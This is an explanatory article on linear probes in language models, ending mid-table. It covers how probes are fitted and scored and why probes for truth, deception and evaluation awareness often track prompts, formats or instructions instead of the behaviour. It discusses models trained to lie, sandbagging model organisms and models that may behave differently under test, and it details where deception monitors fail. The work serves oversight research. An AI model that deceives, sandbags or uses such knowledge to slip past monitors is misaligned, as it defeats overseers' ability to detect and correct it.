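# How linear probes mislead: surface cues, mismatched score scales and unstable thresholds

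## What is a linear probe, and what does a high score show?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a neural network and returns a single score for a concept, such as whether a statement is true, whether a chatbot is lying or whether a prompt comes from a test. Researchers collect labelled examples, run the network on them, and fit the probe to the numbers the network computes, without changing the network. A language model computes these numbers whenever it processes a text, so running a probe takes little extra compute, and it lets researchers examine the model without relying on what it writes. But a good result is hard to interpret, because a probe for lying that scores well has picked up some difference between the lies and the honest answers in its data, and that difference may have little to do with lying.

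Belinkov (2021) traces probing to 2015 in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review. That year Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. They called the classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error on unseen images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

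Later work on language models turned from grammar to safety. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for one that separates test prompts from ordinary use in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. This matters because a model that can tell them apart may behave differently when tested. For deception, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in *Telling FIBS*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed against cyber misuse in its Gemini models. The strongest detectors in the last two projects are more elaborate than a linear probe, but the linear probe remains the most studied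 form and the usual baseline.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model that Nguyen's group probed, has eighty layers. Each layer has a vector for every token, typically several thousand numbers long, and the next layer updates that vector using the vectors at the same and earlier positions. Each of these vectors is called an activation. A 200-token prompt yields 16,000 activations in Llama-3.3-70B, and anyone who builds a probe has to choose which of them to use. The activation at a late token can contain information about everything before it, including a system prompt that a reader of the answer never sees.

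The probe turns an activation h into a score with the formula

s = w·h + b

A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each number in an activation h by a weight, adding up the products and adding an offset b. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as an activation moves in that direction.

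### Two ways to find the weights

Logistic regression converts each score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the score of 0.8 above becomes 0.69. The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, and fitting finds the w and b that minimise the total. Confident mistakes add the most loss. A positive example adds 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.30 at p = 0.1. As Alain and Bengio note, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The probe can still overfit. With several thousand weights and a few hundred examples, some linear rule will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, as *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) does, and measure performance on examples held out of the fit.

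The alternative, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the difference, w = μ₊ − μ₋, as the weight vector. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from only sixteen pairs of contrast prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. This method gives a direction but no offset, so the threshold has to be chosen separately. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) puts the boundary between the classes at w·h = 0, while Nguyen and colleagues chose a threshold on one dataset and used it on the others.

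The two methods can disagree about the direction, and Marks and Tegmark describe when. Suppose that an activation contains truth along a direction u and some other feature along a direction v, so that h = t·u + f·v, where t and f are the strengths of the two. The difference between the class means is then

w = (t₊ − t₋)·u + (f₊ − f₋)·v

where the subscripts mark averages over the true and the false statements. If the other feature is equally strong on average in both classes, its term vanishes and w points along u, as it should. Logistic regression on the same data tilts away from v whenever u and v are not perpendicular, because the tilt separates the training examples by a wider margin. That helps classification on data of the same kind and makes w a worse estimate of the truth direction. But if the other feature is stronger among the true statements, the v term stays in the difference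 of means, and logistic regression has every reason to exploit the feature as well. Neither method protects against a confound.

Logistic regression and difference-of-means probes differ little in accuracy. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that they perform about equally well. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained probes on 80% of a set of true and false statements and tested them on the remaining 20%. Logistic regression scored higher, but the difference of means still did reasonably well. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses both as baselines for detecting deception.

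### Which tokens the probe reads

A text has many tokens, but the probe must produce one score for it. The simplest option is to read a single position, usually the last. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* uses the final token of the response because the whole answer is complete by then. Moving the position by one token can matter. Marks and Tegmark read the punctuation mark at the end of each statement. When they read the final word instead, the main variation sometimes came from the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

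Averaging means scoring every token and taking the mean, which for a linear probe is the same as scoring the average activation. In a long text, this can hide a few high-scoring tokens. If ten tokens in a prompt of a thousand score 5 and the rest score −0.5, the average is about −0.45, close to the −0.5 it would be without those ten. Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem with long prompts and designed probes that use the highest token score instead of the average. With a maximum, however, a longer text has more chances for one token to score high by accident.

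The best way to combine tokens depends on the concept. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six ways on conversations that could lead to serious harm. Using only the last token consistently did badly, and plain or weighted averages did best, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Heidari and colleagues tested a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, and their last-token probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones only in the earliest layers, falling to chance after that. When they averaged the scores, the middle layers separated the prompts too. A chance-level result at one position is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the model.

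### How to measure performance

Take ten invented answers, three of them lies, in order of the score that a deception probe gives them.

| Answer | Label | Score | Flagged at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 2.9 | yes |
| B | honest | 2.2 | yes |
| C | lie | 1.4 | yes |
| D | honest | 0.5 | yes |
| E | honest | −0.2 | no |
| F | lie | −0.6 | no |
| G | honest | −0.9 | no |
| H | honest | −1.3 | no |
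| I | honest | −1.8 | no |
| J | honest | −2.4 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer. It needs no threshold. Three lies and seven honest answers make 21 pairs. Lie A outscores all seven honest answers, lie C outscores six and lie F outscores four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and below 0.5, honest answers tend to score higher than lies. Heidari and colleagues found AUROCs below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

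Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0, the probe flags two lies and two honest answers and misses one lie, so it gets seven of ten answers right. A rule that flags nothing would also get seven right, because seven of the answers are honest. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of lies flagged (2/3) and the share of honest answers left alone (5/7). The probe scores 0.69 and the rule that flags nothing scores 0.50.

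For a monitor of real traffic, the relevant figure is usually the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning the share of lies the probe catches if it may wrongly flag, say, only 1% of honest answers. With seven honest answers, a single false alarm is 14%, so the threshold has to rise above B's score of 2.2, and the probe catches one lie in three. A reliable estimate at 1% takes at least several hundred honest examples. The true-positive rate can be far below the AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues had a probe with a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but in their tests the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. They concluded that such a probe could serve as a first filter before a check that needs more compute, but not alone where a false alarm reaches the user.

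Published scores also tend to be the best of many. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of how well models can identify their own circumstances. They measured the reported AUROCs of the six selected probes, 0.642 to 0.829, on the same data they used to choose the layers, so these scores are probably somewhat too high.

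### What a high score supports

People draw several conclusions from a high score, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that the label is decodable, meaning that a linear rule can recover it from these activations. A stronger conclusion is that the probe tracks the concept it is named after, rather than something that merely accompanies the concept in the data. A separate conclusion is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information did.

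Probes are usually evaluated by their accuracy or AUROC on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Using held-out examples guards against memorisation, and a high score shows that the label is decodable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a model with one billion parameters, so the honest and deceptive responses in that setting are almost certainly linearly separable.

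A high score does not establish which property a probe tracks. If every test prompt in a dataset is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a free-form message, a probe that responds to testing and a probe that responds to lettered answer options will both classify the training examples perfectly. A random split puts the same coincidence into the held-out examples, so both probes will classify those perfectly too, however many there are. Only prompts with one property but not the other can distinguish the probes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used such prompts and found that a standard probe for evaluation awareness labelled 94.5% of ordinary prompts as tests after they were rewritten in benchmark format.

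Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information either. It depends only on stored activations and labels, so it would be the same if the later layers ignored the probe's direction entirely. In an extreme case, Alain and Bengio probed a network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through the layers, so the digit was almost perfectly decodable even though the network had not yet learned to use it. Belinkov remarks that early probing work had largely assumed that models use the information probes find.

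Trained models show a milder version of the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that split the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, into thousands of component features. The researchers ranked the features once by their alignment with a truth probe and once by their influence on the model's true-or-false answer. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%, which is well above chance but means that most of the probe's top features were not among the most influential. Identifying the features that influence the answer requires intervening on the activations.

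In all six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the probe's AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7, so the difference between test prompts and ordinary prompts was decodable. The models seldom wrote that they were being tested, and the probe's scores barely correlated with whether they did. Yet when the researchers pushed activations along the probe's direction during generation, such remarks became more frequent or more explicit, so the direction has at least some influence on the text. It is still unclear what the direction represents, because the test set combined real user conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark, and those differ in many ways besides whether someone is running a test.

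## Why does a training set let a probe learn the wrong thing?

Researchers fit a probe using only activations and labels. If two properties, A and B, have the same value on every training example, labelling the examples by A gives the same labels as labelling them by B, and the same fitting procedure then gives the same weights. The training data therefore can't show whether the probe's score measures A or B, a problem statisticians call a failure of identification.

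As with the multiple-choice questions in the previous section, only examples where properties A and B differ can show which one the probe has learned, and there may be very few of them. If A and B agree on 990 of 1,000 examples, a probe that follows B perfectly still detects A with 99% accuracy, and its ten errors look like ordinary noise.

The fit still returns a single direction, and the property it mostly follows depends on how strongly each property shows up in the activations.

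### An example with two features

Suppose that an activation consists of only two numbers, c for the concept and f for the format of the text. The averages of the positive and negative examples differ by 1 in c and by 4 in f. Within each class, both numbers vary independently around their averages, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means is then w = (1, 4), and up to an offset the score is

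s = c + 4f

Logistic regression would converge to the same direction given enough data, because the difference of means is also the best linear rule for this kind of noise.

The AUROC depends on the gap δ between the average scores of the two classes and on the standard deviation σ of the scores within a class. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean δ and variance 2σ², since the variances of the two scores add up. The chance that the positive example scores higher is therefore

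AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

where d = δ/σ is the separation in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Here σ = √(1² + 4²) = √17, or about 4.12. On new data of the same kind, the gap is 1×1 + 4×4 = 17, so d is 4.12 and the AUROC is Φ(2.92), or 0.998. If format has the same average in both classes but still varies from text to text, the gap shrinks to 1 and the AUROC falls to 0.57. If the classes swap formats, the gap is 1 − 16 = −15 and the AUROC is 0.005.

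| Test data | Gap δ | Separation d | AUROC of w = (1, 4) | AUROC of w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 17 | 4.12 | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Format equal on average | 1 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Format reversed | −15 | −3.64 | 0.005 | 0.76 |

The last column shows a probe that reads only the concept. Its separation is 1 and its AUROC is 0.76 regardless of the format. On held-out data from the training source, its AUROC is much lower than that of the probe that mostly reads format, so anyone using that score to choose between them would choose the wrong one.

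The remedy in this example is to reverse the format in half of the training examples of each class. The format differences then cancel, and the difference of means becomes (1, 0). The held-out AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.76, but the probe is better because it no longer relies on format.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use other features even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. Their probe maximises the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. If some other feature also separates those nearest examples, the probe gives it weight. Suppose the nearest positive example is (1, 0.5) and the nearest negative one is (−1, −0.5), where the first number is the concept. A probe that reads only the concept has a margin of 1. Giving some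 weight to the second number can widen the margin to √1.25, about 1.12, although accuracy was already 100%. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights has the same weakness, because it tends towards the same widest-margin solution under mild conditions.

### Allies and rivals

Nobody knows in advance which numbers in a real language model represent the concept, so Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the competing properties are known exactly. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well gives the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with a single letter, and the prompt specifies which letter stands for which value. The letters change between trials, so no letter has a fixed meaning.

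Each trial has four labels. In the following pair, the secret bit is 1, L stands for 0, and K stands for 1.

| Label | Meaning | Value with an ally | Value with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | value of the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| action | prescribed answer, which is true for allies and false for rivals | 1 | 0 |
| token | alphabetical place of the letter for that answer, 0 if it comes first and 1 if second | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
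| emitted | answer that the model really gave, converted back to a bit | varies by model | varies by model |

Someone who wants a truth probe might well train it where the model is expected to be honest and then apply it where the model may lie. In the game, this means training on ally trials and testing on rival trials. But the truth and action labels are identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so training on ally trials alone cannot distinguish a truth probe from a probe for the prescribed answer.

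The probe's two AUROCs on rival trials, one against truth and one against action, must therefore sum to one. Swapping the labels reverses every pair of a positive and a negative example, so each win becomes a loss, while a tie still counts as half. In the table of ten answers in the previous section, the AUROC for lies was 17/21, and for honest answers it would be 4/21. Jayabahu checked the sum at 751 combinations of model configuration and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. This check confirms only that the code works, because the sum follows from the labels alone.

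In the main experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma-2-9B for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then fitted two kinds of truth probe, one on ally trials only and the other on ally and rival trials together. Both were logistic regressions that read the position just before the answer. At the final layer, the probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 in each run.

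Other models gave similar results, with two exceptions at the bottom of the table.

| Model | Origin of the deception | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted truth probe | Mixed-fitted truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
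| Gemma-2-9B | instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The two exceptions had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which is false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes still ranked rival trials by the truth. The two reward-trained Llama models started from the same weights and played the same game, and their training differed only in step size and batch size. When the labels coincide, a probe may therefore follow the prescribed answer, but it does not have to.

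The inversion also depends on the layer. In the inverted models that Jayabahu followed layer by layer, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed the ranking only at later ones. Perhaps the answer the model is about to give dominates the activations near the output. The experiment cannot show whether an inverted probe tracks the prescribed answer or the model's own answer, because those two labels are also identical when the model plays without errors.

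A linear probe can't recover the truth from the prescribed answer on both ally and rival trials, because the answer would need a positive weight for allies and a negative one for rivals, and the probe has only one weight for it. Adding a feature for the user's role doesn't help, because it shifts all rival scores up or down together. The mixed-fitted probe must therefore use some other feature that carries the bit. It is also not the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, which would rank rival trials correctly and ally trials backwards. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the mixed-fitted and ally-fitted directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one.

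### Why a score below chance does not mean that the truth is gone

A truth probe that works on honest answers but has an AUROC of 0.006 on deceptive ones is ranking the deceptive answers almost perfectly in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of its scores gives an AUROC of 0.994. If the activations contained no trace of the bit, the AUROC would be close to 0.5. The low value can therefore be mistaken for evidence that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it. Reversing the sign does not reveal which feature the scores follow, and that remains unknown.

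Jayabahu cites two earlier studies with AUROCs of about 0.37, one after reinforcement learning and the other on prompted deception. Coinciding labels may not explain those scores, and Jayabahu does not claim that they do. The game shows only that a score below chance is not enough to conclude that information was lost.

Some of the improvement from mixed fitting could come from extra data, since the mixed-fitted probes had about 700 training examples, the ally-fitted ones had about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. Still, it is hard to see how more ally trials could separate two labels that agree on all of them. The records also lack the mixed-fitted probes' AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so we can't directly confirm that one direction works for both kinds of user.

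A more serious limit, which Jayabahu calls the most important, is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may be reading a copy of the input that the model has carried forward rather than what the model believes. A second version of the game partly addresses this. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter, and the model has to work out the bit. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But the model deceived less reliably in this version. In a repeat of the experiment, it answered falsely on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to train the behaviour with rewards failed.

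Fitting a probe on mixed data also requires correctly labeled examples of deception, and a developer may not have any if nobody has caught the model lying. Many researchers instead instruct a model to lie. The instruction then appears only in the examples labeled deceptive, so the probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

### Does it help to drop the labels?

If labels cannot separate truth from the features that correlate with it, one could try to find truth without labels. This was part of the appeal of contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method assumes that a model's knowledge should be consistent, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. They argued that few other features would have this property.

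CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then normalises the activations of all "Yes" texts by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, and does the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from simply reading the last word. The probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text, and training minimises

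[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

summed over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises indecision. For p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.1 the loss is 0.01, for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and for 0.9 and 0.9 it is 1.45. No step of the training asks whether cats are mammals.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, there is a probe that outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the question has the property, and the reverse if it does not. Its two probabilities always add up to one and it is never undecided, so the loss is exactly zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express such a solution or that training finds it, so both have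 to be tested by experiment.

The first experiment used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Without the added words, CCS and two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, classified the reviews well. With the added words, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS did so perfectly in many of its runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

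A probe that detects "Banana" has a high CCS loss, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and so get the same probability. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation of how CCS can still learn to separate "Banana" from "Shed". Suppose the model also represents a combination of the label and the final word, which is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two cases. This combination has opposite values within each pair, as the loss requires, and the resulting classifier separates the two words. Normalisation does not remove it, because half the texts labelled "positive" have a high value and half a low one, and subtracting their average leaves that difference in place.

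Few datasets contain a cue as crude as a random "Banana". In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a subtler one, the randomly chosen opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that the probe may only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. The identification problem therefore also applies to interpreting the distractor.

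Labels protect against this kind of distractor. "Banana" was equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it could not help a supervised probe predict sentiment, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments. A supervised probe is still vulnerable to features that vary with the label, while an unsupervised probe is vulnerable to any prominent feature, even one unrelated to the truth.

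### A partial repair

Cluster-Norm, which Laurito and colleagues propose, changes the normalisation. It first averages the two activations in each pair. Truth and the word "positive" or "negative" differ within a pair, so they should largely cancel out, while "Banana" or "Shed" remains. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, ideally into a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group. Finally, the method normalises the activations within each group, again separately for the two endings, and trains an unsupervised probe as before. Within the "Banana" group, the troublesome combination has the same value for every text ending in "positive", so subtracting the average removes it. Truth still varies among those texts, so subtracting the average does not remove it.

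On film reviews with random words, Cluster-Norm raised the average accuracy in Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for the PCA-based method. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94, so Cluster-Norm closed a little more than half of the gap for CCS. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the PCA-based method only rose from 0.68 to 0.69. Laurito and colleagues also found that distractors generally had a weaker effect than Farquhar's group had reported. In Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes tracked Alice's opinion.

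Cluster-Norm works only if the distractor forms recognisable groups and the average of a pair contains no information about the truth. It also does not remove the effect of prompt wording. When the researchers asked Mistral-7B to judge true and false claims, CCS had an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that introduced a careful Professor Smith. With Cluster-Norm, the accuracies were 0.65 and 0.76. There was no distractor for Cluster-Norm to remove, and mentioning the professor apparently changed the feature that the probe was supposed to find.

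Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to persist in methods that come after CCS. A language model has to predict what many different people would write, so it probably represents many sets of beliefs, each of which can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few such candidates, so researchers could list them and check each one. Farquhar's group doubts that the list would be short, but this is a conjecture about what models represent that their experiments do not settle.

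*Three Challenges and Two Hopes for Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) later tested a wider range of methods, including some that train on easy labelled questions and then move to hard ones. The tests included mathematics problems with distracting features added to the prompts and classification datasets with several prominent features. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining them helped only in part.

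## How does a probe come to detect the prompt instead of the behaviour?

To collect lies from a language model, researchers often ask it the same question twice, once with a system prompt that tells it to be honest and once with one that tells it to be dishonest. A probe trained on this data can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. This can happen even if the probe reads only the answer, because the activations of the answer's tokens also depend on the text before them.

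### How the instruction reaches the answer

A layer updates each token's activation partly through attention, which adds a weighted sum of information from that token and the earlier ones. Suppose that the model's answer is the same true sentence in both runs, and that the two system prompts differ in a single token, "honest" or "dishonest". In the first layer, a token in the answer might give that word a weight of 0.1. If v_h and v_d stand for the information it takes from the two words, its activations in the two runs differ by about

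0.1 · (v_d − v_h)

because all the other words are the same. Later layers transform this difference and usually add to it, since the tokens in between now carry it as well.

The instruction can shift the activations much less than a change of topic does, such as from whales to copper. But each sentence occurs in both classes, so its content cancels when we subtract one class mean from the other, while the shift remains if it points in a similar direction every time. A probe fitted to such examples can only learn the instruction's effect on the activations. That effect may be only a trace of the word "dishonest", or it may be a state that the word causes and that also occurs when a model deceives someone without being told to, which is what a deception monitor needs to detect.

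### Goldowsky-Dill's training design

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built their best-known probe this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and many later studies use it as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. One system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researchers insert the same fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", as the model's response after both prompts. A logistic regression then learns to predict which prompt came before a response token from that token's activation. It leaves out the last five tokens of the response, so it uses activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the words that make the statement true or false.

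Jayabahu quotes Goldowsky-Dill's group as noting that the inserted facts in this training set "are not written by the model and contain no actual deception". The design relies on the prompt putting the model in a deceptive state, even though someone else has supplied a true answer.

According to Jayabahu, the probe's AUROCs on deception scenarios outside the training data ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. In one scenario, a model conceals insider trading, and in another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). These scenarios are very different from statements about whales, so the probe must detect something more general than the wording of two prompts. But a scenario about insider trading also contains a lot of text about secrecy and incentives. Goldowsky-Dill's group acknowledged that the probe depends partly on whether the scenario is about deception, not only on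 whether the response is deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues report that it also often flags harmless fiction and role-play.

### Deceptive prompts without lies

If a model is told to lie but answers correctly, a probe that detects lies and one that detects the instruction should disagree. For its main dataset, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* had Gemma 3 models of four sizes answer 1,000 factual questions under an honest prompt and under a prompt asking for a false answer. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers still contained the correct answer.

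The probe separated these failed lies from honest answers just as well as it separated the successful ones.

| Model | AUROC, answers checked as false | AUROC, answers not checked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

If a share q of the answers in the last column were true, a perfect detector of false answers would score them like honest answers. They would outscore honest answers only half the time, so the detector's AUROC would be 1 − q/2. With q at one half it would be 0.75, and an AUROC of 0.999 would require q to be 0.002. The check for false answers was crude, because it only looked for the expected answer in the response. It counted "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But for the probe to be a detector of falsehood, the check would have to be wrong about nearly every answer in the last column. *Pressure-Testing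 Deception Probes in LLMs* concludes that the probe detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not it lies.

Probes could also read the instruction from early layers, exceeding an AUROC of 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers in all four models. The study excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing its best probe, to avoid reading the system prompt. This can't have been enough, because later layers can also attend to the prompt.

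In an additional experiment with the game of allies and rivals, Jayabahu removed the lies. The system prompt contained an honest or a deceptive instruction, but the inserted response did not state any value for the secret bit, so nothing in it could be false and no AUROC for lying could be calculated. As in Goldowsky-Dill's design, the probe read all the response tokens except the last five. Its scores still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 in models from two families, but they predicted the secret bit no better than chance.

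Those high values come from a lenient split, in which every test example shared a round of the game with some training example. When Jayabahu held out both the rounds and some of the wordings of the instruction, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. The training set was also smaller, so we can't say how much of the drop came from unfamiliar wording. Even so, a probe that detects the instruction with an AUROC of 0.95 can look like a good lie detector on data where the model usually obeys.

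How good it looks depends on two rates that researchers can measure without any probe. Suppose that half of the examples have each instruction, and that the model lies at a rate d_h under the honest one and d_d under the deceptive one. Then the label "deceptive instruction" agrees with the label "lie" on a share

½ · [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of the examples. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions perfectly and the share was 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant trials under the honest instruction and on 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives 0.785. Under a deceptive instruction that only hinted at lying, Gemma lied on 3.8% of trials and the share fell to 0.519. A perfect detector of the instruction would therefore be almost useless for detecting lies in the last case and flawless in the first.

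### Removing the text that gives a behaviour away

Like the system prompt, a model's reasoning can reveal what the model is doing. A sandbagging model, for example, may write that it intends to fail. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

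They also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given an undesirable behaviour so it can be studied. These models showed the behaviour without ever putting it into words. The AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

The filtered results directly compare the same evaluation with and without the telltale text. The model organism results are harder to interpret because they come from different models, and training may have changed how those models represent the behaviour. But they are closer to the case that worries developers. A model that has learned to sandbag has no instruction in its prompt for attention to carry forward, and the probe's AUROC of 0.51 there was too close to chance to be useful.

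### Both answers under one prompt

Another way to stop a probe from relying on the prompt is to compare lies with honest answers that follow the same prefix. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this with role-play, using system prompts for fifteen personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five come from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five from history, such as a medieval physician. Each prompt described its persona but did not tell the model what to answer.

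Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. For example, when asked whether the 1969 moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it in Hollywood. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly in all three models, and the first author checked the answers by hand.

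Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a role. One can object that a model playing a flat-earther is not lying, and a probe that doesn't flag role-play might be working as its developers want.

In the original data, the system prompt perfectly predicts whether the answer is true. The researchers therefore put both the true and the false answer after the persona prompt, "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist". As a control, they also put both answers after the assistant prompt. They tested eight probes from earlier work and an adapted version of one of them. The table shows selected results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks every true answer as more honest than every false one.

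| Training examples for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Cooney: replies to "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
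| Cundy: true and false answers after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| Simple facts in chat format, true or false | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |

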